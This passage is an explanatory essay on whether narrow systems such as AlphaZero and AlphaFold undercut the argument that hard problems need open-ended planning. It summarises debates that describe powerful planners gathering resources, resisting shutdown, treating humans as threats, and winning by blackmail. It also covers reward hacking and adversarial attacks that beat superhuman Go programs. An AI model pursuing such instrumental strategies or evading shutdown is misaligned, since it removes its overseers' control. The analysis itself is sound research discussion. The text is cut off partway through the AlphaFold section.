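# Narrow superhuman systems and the claim that hard problems need open-ended planning

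## The claim, and why narrow systems are brought against it

Narrow systems are computer programs built and trained for one kind of task. Some do it far better than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go at a level no human player reaches. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and its AlphaProof finds proofs of mathematical statements. General models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can be used for many kinds of task.

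People cite these narrow programs in a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. Some writers hold that a machine able to solve very hard problems will have to search for plans in the open world, and will then find strategies such as gathering resources or preventing people from switching it off. Others answer that AlphaZero and similar programs solved hard problems without doing any of this. If narrow systems can also solve hard problems in science and engineering, people could get much of what they want from powerful AI and avoid the danger. But the successes so far are poor evidence about the remaining problems if they came only because the problems were unusually well defined.

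An open-ended plan search looks for a course of action among everything that anyone could do in the world, with no preset list of permitted actions. A system has a fixed action space if its designers decide before it runs which moves or outputs it can produce. An instrumental strategy is one that helps to reach many different goals, such as acquiring money.

### Where the claim comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be lethal. He set out much of his reasoning in a written conversation in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a more hopeful view. The two tried to find out where they disagreed, and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated.

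Ngo asked whether people might build machines that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky answered with a description of problem-solving that leaves out minds and motives. A result function turns an input into a result, and a scoring function turns the result into a score. Solving the problem means finding an input whose result scores high. For a chess player, the input is a move, the result is the course of the game after it, and the score is based on the outcome. For a doctor, the input is a treatment and the result is how the patient's body responds. Yudkowsky said he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if such problems turned out not to be search problems.

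Yudkowsky chose this abstract wording because listeners kept proposing systems that they thought didn't fit the description. Ngo proposed a planner that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never acts on them. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer. But such a planner still chooses plans by their outcomes, and if someone enters the actual situation as the hypothetical one, it produces plans that would work in the real world.

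Another of Yudkowsky's points, about f, is that even a simple goal takes complicated action when the world is complicated. He compared giving an official a goal with giving him a book of regulations for every circumstance he might meet. A book good enough to work would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that", because the rules would have to account for every detail of the world. An official who observes the world and searches for the right actions himself can manage without the book.

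Yudkowsky qualified his argument in two ways that affect what a counterexample can show. He asked readers not to present any one argument from the conversation as his main idea, since he had picked each to meet a particular objection. And when Ngo summarized him as saying that a machine able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a very general way, he objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He was describing what the first sufficiently capable systems are likely to look like by default. So one narrow system that solves one hard problem doesn't contradict anything he said, though a long run of them might.

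Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that the danger lies in the plan itself. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a high-speed computer simulation of a human brain). Bensinger claims that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. First, the project is so hard that success usually brings enough knowledge and ability to do many other dangerous things. Second, the plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Third, humans are both a resource and a threat, since their bodies and food consist of usable matter and they might build a rival AI. He makes this claim about the vast majority of successful plans, but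 not all of them.

### Three links

The combined argument is that hard problems need search, that the search must range over the open world, and that such a search finds instrumental strategies.

A family that has to rent a flat in a crowded city before the end of the month has no formula for finding one. They have to search, which means thinking up options, guessing where each would lead and comparing them. They start with the listing sites, but the good flats go before they can visit. So they ask a colleague whose neighbour is moving out, offer to repaint a shabby place in return for lower rent, and try to get three more weeks from their present landlord. They are searching in an open world, where nobody could have listed these options in advance because what is worth trying depends on what the family learns along the way. Savings, a car and a phone that stays on help whichever flat they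 end up with, and so does talking round a brother-in-law who wants to call the whole thing off. A family with more cunning and no scruples would forge references and get rival applicants struck off. These strategies come from the task itself, so nobody has to give the family a love of money or a fear of interruption first.

Suppose a program sorts three hundred listings by rent and travelling time. Its fixed action space is the set of possible orderings of those listings, and no ordering adds to anyone's savings or changes the brother-in-law's mind. The program may well sort better than the family could, but someone had to collect the listings and decide how much a minute of travel is worth, and someone still has to make the calls, visit the homes and sign the lease.

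Whether hard problems require search depends on how broadly one defines "search". Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, recognizes things without appearing to search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. He argued that a whole cat does find movements that catch the mouse, though much of the finding happened earlier, through evolution and through small adjustments to its brain after each success or failure. Similarly, a neural network that gives its answer in a single pass may do no searching when someone uses it, but its ability may still come from a search through possible settings during training. If all of that counts, almost any solved problem involved search, and the interesting disagreement is about what the search covers.

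Part of Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo about why planning should cover the open world was that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that training will tend to find patterns that work for all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. Those patterns then work for other things too, just as a system trained to drive red cars will by default be able to drive blue ones. Bensinger, in the MIRI essay, contrasts the physical world with a Go board. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, considers only sequences of board positions. Nobody can simulate the physical world in full detail, so a system that reasons about it has to choose which parts to consider and how closely, and its rules of thumb for choosing must be general. Even so, Bensinger suspects that a narrow system could in principle perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, though he expects people to build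 general reasoners first.

Ngo thought there might be a bias in the opposite direction, because people tend to lump human abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky accepted the general point. He agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the separate brain areas behind them, would too readily assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Neither had a theory of the mechanisms that could settle how much mathematics, for example, has in common with the pursuit of power. This is one reason actual systems are such important evidence in the dispute.

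The link to instrumental strategies comes mostly from what makes a plan robust. In his notes on the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares observed that a plan that succeeds despite obstacles must include ways to correct its course. A person reaching for the off switch is one more obstacle to such a plan, so it is odd to want a powerful plan that still allows people to shut it down. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalized dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Wentworth's character says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, mostly in ways that are unfriendly to human values.

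Critics can object here because a fact about most plans doesn't establish how a given system picks one. In a reply copied beneath the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the researcher Quintin Pope objected that the usual method of training neural networks is nothing like drawing at random from everything that would score well. Bensinger had conceded in a footnote that a randomly drawn plan is not a particularly good approximation of a machine-learning system, though he thinks it is a better one, in the ways that matter, than a civilization of brilliant humans.

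### The counterexamples and the reply

The strongest version of the counterexample argument appears in a comment under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, evidently by Ngo, since the writer mentions a disagreement between "Eliezer and I". The commenter takes the argument about cancer and substitutes other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, because people have written programs that win and threaten nobody. The commenter is willing to grant it for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure every time, anyone who applies it to cancer must explain why it holds there when it fails for chess.

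The fact that people find a task difficult doesn't explain why it would need open-ended planning. The commenter adds that human brains are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why programs overtook people at chess so easily. Curing cancer may demand a lot of initiative and wide-ranging planning from people only because they are bad at the more direct route. Each time a narrow system solves a hard problem, this possibility becomes a little more credible for the next one.

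K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a general account of advanced AI on similar grounds. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence had mostly assumed a mind-like system that pursues goals, while AI development was producing systems quite unlike minds, which provide services by performing tasks. In an earlier talk of the same title (EA Global, 2018), he described agents as one kind of product the technology can yield rather than its basis.

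Defenders of the claim reply that people had formalized these problems first, meaning that they had written down the states, allowed actions and test of success in a form a machine could run. Another commenter in the same thread said that chess programs stay within bounds because programmers can describe the whole space of chess and confine the search to it. A person told only to be good at chess, without that confinement, would buy a copy of the chess program Stockfish. A third commenter imagined an advice-giving machine that looks for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The machine recommends asking him how his trip to Madrid went, so that he will fear exposure of an affair and lose on purpose. Programs with a fixed action space have succeeded only at chess as a board game, which is a different problem from winning a match by any means available in the world.

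One might reply on Ngo's behalf that the distinction is fair as far as it goes but concedes a lot, since the commenter who had swapped in the other tasks agreed that systems with more freedom to act would do them better. But he denied that such systems are necessary, so he saw no reason to be confident that training a system to do a task very well would produce them. Someone else suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The response was to ask why danger should begin at that degree of difficulty and entanglement rather than at half or ten times as much, and nobody in the thread gave a figure.

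In his notes on the 2021 conversation, Soares credited Ngo with the view that progress "from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold" shows how far people can get without powerful planners. Soares thought that such systems work by memorizing vast numbers of shallow patterns. He admitted being surprised by how much this could do, but still expected a sharp change before machines made plans good enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky said that if designing molecular machines posed no challenge different in kind from predicting protein structures, people could perhaps safely do it with an "AlphaFold 3", then an imaginary successor. He did not believe that this condition was met.

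The reply about formalization is easier to test than the reply about shallow patterns. One can check a system's design to see what its makers wrote down beforehand and how much of the difficulty lay in writing it. It is much harder to establish whether a network has learned shallow patterns or deep ones, and a defender who waits for each success and then calls it shallow is no longer making predictions.

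### What "narrow" can mean

Writers use "narrow" in at least three senses. A system can be narrow in its training data, if it has learned only from Go games. It can be narrow in its allowed actions, if it can only place a stone on a board. And it can be narrow in its objective, if its score measures a single thing, such as winning.

The usual definitions of narrow AI don't separate these senses. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the futurist Ray Kurzweil, for whom narrow AI performs a specific function that once required human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes of superhuman performance in narrow domains. Their own example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, is narrow in every sense, so it hardly matters which sense a writer means. It does matter for systems that are narrow in only some senses. A general language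 model behind a filter that lets through only legal chess moves has broad training data and narrow actions. An AI agent with a web browser and the sole instruction to raise a shop's sales has a narrow objective and a very wide choice of actions. The imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has an extremely narrow objective, and it is a standard example of a dangerous AI.

The actions a system is allowed to take matter most to the claim about open-ended planning. Narrow data may also help, since a system that has learned nothing about people would have little basis for outwitting them. A narrow objective gives no protection, and a short list of outputs does not isolate a system from the world. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky remarked that it makes no obvious difference to safety whether a superintelligent designer of molecular machines sends its DNA sequences straight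 to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email.

### Training, searching and scoring

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned reward. Each action takes the system from one state to another, and at some point it receives a reward in the form of a number. In chess, this might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Over many games, the procedure changes the numbers inside the system so that moves which tended to precede wins become more likely. Nobody has to show it a correct move. The difficulty is that the reward may arrive only at the end, so the procedure has to work out how much credit each earlier move deserves.

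Tree search happens when the system chooses a move. The program starts from the current position, branches to every position one move could produce, repeats this from each new position, and evaluates where the branches lead. With about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, looking two moves ahead (one by each player) gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play, four ahead gives about 1.5 million, and ten ahead gives nearly 3 quadrillion. Practical programs therefore follow only promising branches and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. Reinforcement learning can supply those estimates.

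Both methods need a score, and a checker is the program or procedure that provides it without human judgement. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof-checking program determines whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. Many tasks have no such exact test, so people use a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. Suppose the family with the housing problem has a program write letters to landlords and scores it by the number of replies. The program may learn to promise double the rent, which brings in many replies but doesn't get the family a flat. This is score exploitation, also known as reward hacking, in which the score goes up through a flaw in the checker or the objective while the problem remains unsolved. It doesn't require open-ended plan search, since the program in this example only wrote letters.

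Not every intermediate aim should be counted as an instrumental strategy. Chess players try to control the centre of the board for much the same reason that the family wants savings, because it helps in many of the situations that may follow. But control of the centre is a subgoal within chess and can't be used for anything outside the game, such as buying a computer or disabling an off switch.

The same questions therefore apply to each case. What did the system search through (board positions, proofs, designs or actions in the world), and did it search during training, in use or both? Who set the allowed actions and the score? Which subgoals appeared, and did any reach beyond the task? Did the system exploit its score, and if so, how did anyone notice? What work did people still do, such as choosing the problem, writing it in a form a machine could run, testing the answer and acting on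 it?

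## AlphaZero: planning inside the rules of a board game

Chess is the standard counterexample to the claim that hard problems need open-ended planning, and AlphaZero is a useful case because it clearly does plan. Before each move, it compares thousands of possible continuations and chooses based on where they lead. In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that this one method had beaten the champion programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and DeepMind's own best published program in Go.

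Older chess programs such as Deep Blue and Stockfish relied on knowledge that strong players and programmers had coded by hand, such as how to weigh a safe king against an extra pawn. AlphaZero started from the rules alone. Chess and shogi are far too large for any computer to search completely. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi.

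### Positions, moves and the network

AlphaZero's neural network takes numbers as input, so its designers had to encode each chess position as numbers. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the format as a stack of 8 × 8 grids with one cell for each square. One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Eleven more do the same for the player's other kinds of piece and all six of the opponent's, and another two record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these 14 grids for each of the last eight positions, which makes 112. Seven further grids give the player's colour, the move count, each side's castling rights and the number of moves without progress, bringing the total to 119.

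Moves have a fixed format too. In chess, the network assigns a probability to each of 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 conceivable moves. The 8 × 8 represents the square a piece leaves. Of the 73 options for each square, 56 are straight-line moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight are knight's moves, and nine cover the rare cases in which a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes something other than a queen. Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. Shogi has 11,259 moves, and Go has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

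This list is a fixed action space. DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), lists three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search: to work out the position after a move, to determine which moves are legal, and to recognize the end of the game. The search therefore can't follow an illegal line, whatever the network outputs.

For each position, the network outputs a set of move probabilities, **p**, and a value, v. The probabilities are a guess at which moves are worth examining. The value is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates the result of the game for the player to move.

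### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero improves on these guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which works by repeated sampling. Each sample, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves through the part of the tree the program has already explored. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the value to update its statistics for every move along the path.

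The important step is the choice of which move to follow. At each position s, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave it, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N(s) is the number that have taken any move from this position. C(s) controls how much the program explores, and it grows slowly as the search goes on. *Chess AI* (2021) gives it as C(s) = 1.25 + ln((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652), with the constants that DeepMind used for board games. It stays close to 1.25 for the first few hundred simulations.

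Suppose a position has three legal moves, and 100 simulations have already passed through it. Then √N(s) is 10, and with invented numbers the calculation looks like this:

| Move | Q | P | Earlier visits | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture a pawn | 0.10 | 0.60 | 59 | 1.25 × 0.60 × 10 / 60 = 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Sacrifice a knight | 0.20 | 0.10 | 24 | 1.25 × 0.10 × 10 / 25 = 0.050 | 0.250 |
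| Retreat the king | −0.05 | 0.30 | 17 | 1.25 × 0.30 × 10 / 18 = 0.208 | 0.158 |

The next simulation follows the knight sacrifice, which the network had given a low probability but which has led to good positions so far. Suppose it finds a strong defence and returns a value of −0.55. The average for the sacrifice falls to (24 × 0.20 − 0.55) / 25 = 0.17, its sum drops to about 0.218, and the following simulation tries the recapture. The search runs more simulations on moves that look good or have been tried less often, and one bad result can redirect it.

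When its time for a move runs out, the program plays the move it tried in the most simulations. In one game against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues recorded the state of the search after 100 simulations and at intervals up to a million. The program examined advancing the c-file pawn, then settled on advancing the d-file pawn.

Stockfish assumes the best reply at every turn and carries one evaluation back up the tree, so a single misjudgement deep in the search can decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue in the preprint that errors in the network's estimates then tend to cancel out.

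### Learning from its own games

The network starts with random settings, so it plays poorly at first. AlphaZero plays both sides of each training game, running 800 simulations per move. To keep the games varied, it adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and chooses moves with probability proportional to their visits, rather than always playing the most-visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, on the same scale from −1 to +1.

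Each position from these games becomes a training example with two targets, the result z and the proportions **π** in which the search had visited the moves. Training adjusts the network's settings θ so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term penalizes move probabilities that differ from the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search spread its visits 70%, 20% and 10% over three moves and the network had guessed 50%, 30% and 20%, the term is about 0.89. A perfect match would give about 0.80, the lowest possible value for that spread. The third term discourages needlessly large network weights.

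AlphaZero improves itself because its search usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess. Training moves that guess towards the search's choice, so the next search starts from a better guess and can go deeper with the same number of simulations. People still decided how to encode the board, what counted as a good result and when to declare an overlong game a draw.

### Results against other programs

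DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game and played every match with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | about 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | about 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

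The training times sound short because many machines worked in parallel. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. One of the 5,000 chips would have needed about five years to generate the chess games by itself. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish in chess and 25 million for Elmo in shogi. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time, so it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Silver and colleagues think the network may make up for the lower count by concentrating on the most promising lines.

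DeepMind ran these matches itself, on unequal hardware. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used. The preprint had reported a shorter match of 100 games at a minute per move. For the journal, DeepMind switched to tournament time limits and added matches against a newer Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and from set starting positions, and AlphaZero won every match.

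### Subgoals on the board

AlphaZero worked out many of the aims that human players learn from books, though nobody told it what a rook is worth or that a king should stay safe. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that it discovered common openings, king safety and sound pawn structure during self-play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed its games with Natasha Regan, told them that it plays to keep its own pieces active and mobile and to restrict its opponent's. It gives less weight to material (the total value of the pieces) than other programs do, and it will give up pieces early for advantages that appear only much later.

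This is planning by any ordinary standard. A player who gives up a bishop for open lines accepts a loss now for a benefit later. Such play also closely resembles instrumental strategies, since AlphaZero gains a general-purpose advantage and takes away its opponent's ability to interfere.

But like control of the centre, each of these subgoals is a state of the board. The search tree consists of positions joined by legal moves, and the network evaluates each position from its 119 grids. The grids don't record how tired a human opponent is or whether someone is about to switch the computer off, and none of the 4,672 moves would affect either. To ask a grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, AlphaZero would need a model of the grandmaster and a way to speak to him. An AI agent that plays chess through an ordinary computer has more options, such as editing the file that stores the position.

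Further evidence comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), in which Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people what AlphaZero has learned. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to chess concepts, and kept those that another AI system could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterward on new positions of the same kinds. The trial was very small, but it matters that the researchers could convey the concepts using only chess positions and moves.

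### What the search contributes

AlphaZero's strength comes partly from its network and partly from its search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the contribution of each in a tournament among chess programs. They used Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. AlphaZero reached 1,777 when it played the network's most probable move and 1,992 when it used the network's values without further search. When it searched with 400 simulations per move, it reached 2,470. That is 478 points above the version that used only the network's values, so AlphaZero with search should score about 94% against that version.

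The experiment mainly tested how well a network could play without search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games played on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which yielded 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without examining the moves that could follow.

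The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Nearly every game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before, so the network can't have memorized its moves. But in the tournament its rating was 2,299, well below AlphaZero with search and more than 600 points below Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search but can't yet fully reproduce it.

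A network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on AlphaZero's principles, also shows how much a single evaluation can contain. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position in which the network finds the only move that saves the game. The move sets up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Recognizing a fortress by calculation alone is hard because the attacker can shuffle pieces for a very long time without making progress.

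These results are weaker evidence than they first seem against the first link of the claim, that hard problems need search. As with Yudkowsky's cat, much of the searching had happened earlier. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce the estimates from which the DeepMind network learned.

A network may also look ahead within a single evaluation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined an earlier Leela transformer that processes each square of the board separately. By altering its internal activity one square at a time, they found that in many positions the choice of first move depended unusually strongly on the activity at squares that mattered only later in the best line. They also found parts of the network that pass information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A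 simple program reading the internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues selected positions with a clear best line, so their result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. But it does mean we can't assume a system isn't planning just because its designers left out a search procedure. For the dispute about risk, though, what a system plans about matters more, and this network's planning is still about squares and pieces.

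### How far "superhuman" goes

DeepMind's case that AlphaZero is superhuman rests on a chain of matches. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo Zero then beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none, and AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero. These matches show how strong a program is against opponents that play good moves, but not how it would do against someone who plays strange moves to confuse it.

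Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

The attacker is not good at Go. In its most successful strategy, it gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

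KataGo's developers began to train it on positions of this kind. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training attacker and defender against each other over many rounds, and using a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

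The training method may be part of the reason. Trudeau (2023), in a thesis at the University of Alberta, notes that the accuracy of AlphaZero's estimates is limited by the positions it has encountered in training. It starts every training game from the opening position and varies only the first few moves at random, so it encounters few of the positions deeper in the game tree. Two copies of a strong program would seldom build the ring when playing each other.

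AlphaZero was not tested in these experiments. KataGo remains far better than any human in normal play, but an opponent can deliberately create some positions in which it is not superhuman. Even when they were losing, the programs responded only by placing stones.

### Which link the case breaks

By 2025, the strongest chess engine was no longer AlphaZero but Stockfish 17, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Stockfish 17 combines the older style of search with a neural network that evaluates positions. DeepMind reused AlphaZero's method for mathematics in AlphaProof, where proof steps take the place of moves.

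AlphaZero is a counterexample to the second link in the argument, that the search for a solution to a hard problem must range over the open world. Chess, shogi and Go are hard for people, and good play takes long-range planning, yet the program searched only moves within the game. A space of 10<sup>47</sup> positions is enormous but closed. More computing power would let AlphaZero look deeper into the game without adding to its list of moves. This disproves the claim only in its universal form, which Yudkowsky had declined to defend.

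AlphaZero's limits came from its list of moves, not its objective, which it pursued without compromise. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) classes it as a goal-directed system that optimizes for an explicit reward.

AlphaZero doesn't test the third link, from open-ended search to instrumental strategies, because it never searches the open world. Its play does give defenders of the claim some support, because a planner with no instructions except to win learned to value freedom of action for itself and to deny it to its opponent. They can fairly say that they would expect the same behavior from a planner acting in a world larger than a board.

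The defenders can also reply that games are, as the University of Washington computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine, "a very, very unusual thing". Both players see the whole board, the rules determine exactly what each move does, and the score measures what the designers want. Domingos contrasted this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter, and which learned to use racist insults because they were very effective at that. The roboticist Chelsea Finn pointed to the need for a perfect simulation. A robot arm can learn the basics in a simulator, but learning to screw on a bottle cap also takes practice with real caps.

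DeepMind removed one of these conditions within a year. MuZero, described in a 2019 follow-up paper, learns a model of how a game responds to moves and uses it to plan. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games and also learned 57 Atari video games, so people don't always have to write down the rules by which a problem's states change. They still had to supply a score, a set of actions (eight in *Ms. Pac-Man*), and a game that the program could play over and over.

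In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger when it searched up to a hundred times longer than it had in training. In the Atari games, the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations per move, and much longer searches made its play slightly worse. DeepMind's researchers presume that the learned model was less accurate for Atari, and a planner gains little by looking further ahead with an inaccurate model.

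## AlphaFold: predicting protein structures without planning

Unlike AlphaZero, DeepMind's AlphaFold doesn't choose moves. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and people decide what to do with that structure. AlphaFold matters in the dispute because it works on a problem from nature rather than an invented game, and one that biologists had worked on for half a century.

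A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen in the blood. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's amino acid sequence from its gene, but finding its shape takes advanced experiments because proteins are too small to see through an optical microscope. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that determining a single structure takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have solved about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, which covers less than 0.1% of known sequences.

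### Why the problem lasted fifty years

In principle, a computer could work out a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain why this approach had little success. Simulating the molecules takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and accurate models of the physics are hard to produce. A computer also can't check every possible shape. Even if each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup> possible shapes, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>.

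Other researchers looked for clues in evolution. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids in a chain touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes the 12th bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the 80th becomes smaller. The two will therefore tend to change together across many species, and a program can use this pattern to infer that they lie close together in space. Before AlphaFold 2, programs that used such clues fell far short of experimental accuracy for most proteins without a close relative of known structure.

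The field also needed a reliable way to measure progress, since people who already know a structure can easily convince themselves that their method would have predicted it. In 1994 John Moult and others set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since. The organizers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not released, or are about to solve. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, competing groups typically have three weeks to submit their predictions.

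### Inside AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 starts with evolutionary information about the target protein. Standard programs search databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, for related sequences and arrange them in a table called an alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position. The network also receives a few known structures of related proteins, where they exist.

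The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One holds numbers for every position in every aligned sequence. The other holds numbers for every pair of amino acids in the target, and describes how the two relate in space. For a protein of 384 amino acids, that makes 384 × 384 = 147,456 pairs. Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks updates both tables. Correlations in the alignment change the pair table, and the pair table influences which parts of the alignment the network uses.

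The distances between pairs must all be consistent with a single structure. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The designers therefore made the network update its information about each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to. This makes the distance rule easier for the network to learn, though the designers did not write the rule into the program.

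The second main part, the structure module, turns these tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid's piece of the backbone as a rigid object with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them step by step. They don't have to stay joined as they move, so the network can correct one region without moving the rest of the chain. A penalty added late in training discourages broken joints, and a conventional physics program fixes any that remain in the predicted structure. This final step makes the structure more chemically plausible but no more accurate.

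The network then takes its own output as input and runs again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how a structure develops over these passes, they trained extra structure modules to produce a shape after every block. Four passes through 48 blocks gave 192 intermediate shapes. The network found the shape of one bacterial protein within a few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts until almost the end.

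AlphaFold 2's loss measures how far the predicted atoms are from those in an experimental structure. A prediction may be correct but face a different way, so the program first lines up the two structures at one amino acid and measures the error of every atom. It then repeats this for every other amino acid. Apart from a scaling factor, the main loss is

Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> min(c, ‖R<sub>k</sub>⁻¹(x<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>) − R′<sub>k</sub>⁻¹(x′<sub>i</sub> − t′<sub>k</sub>)‖)

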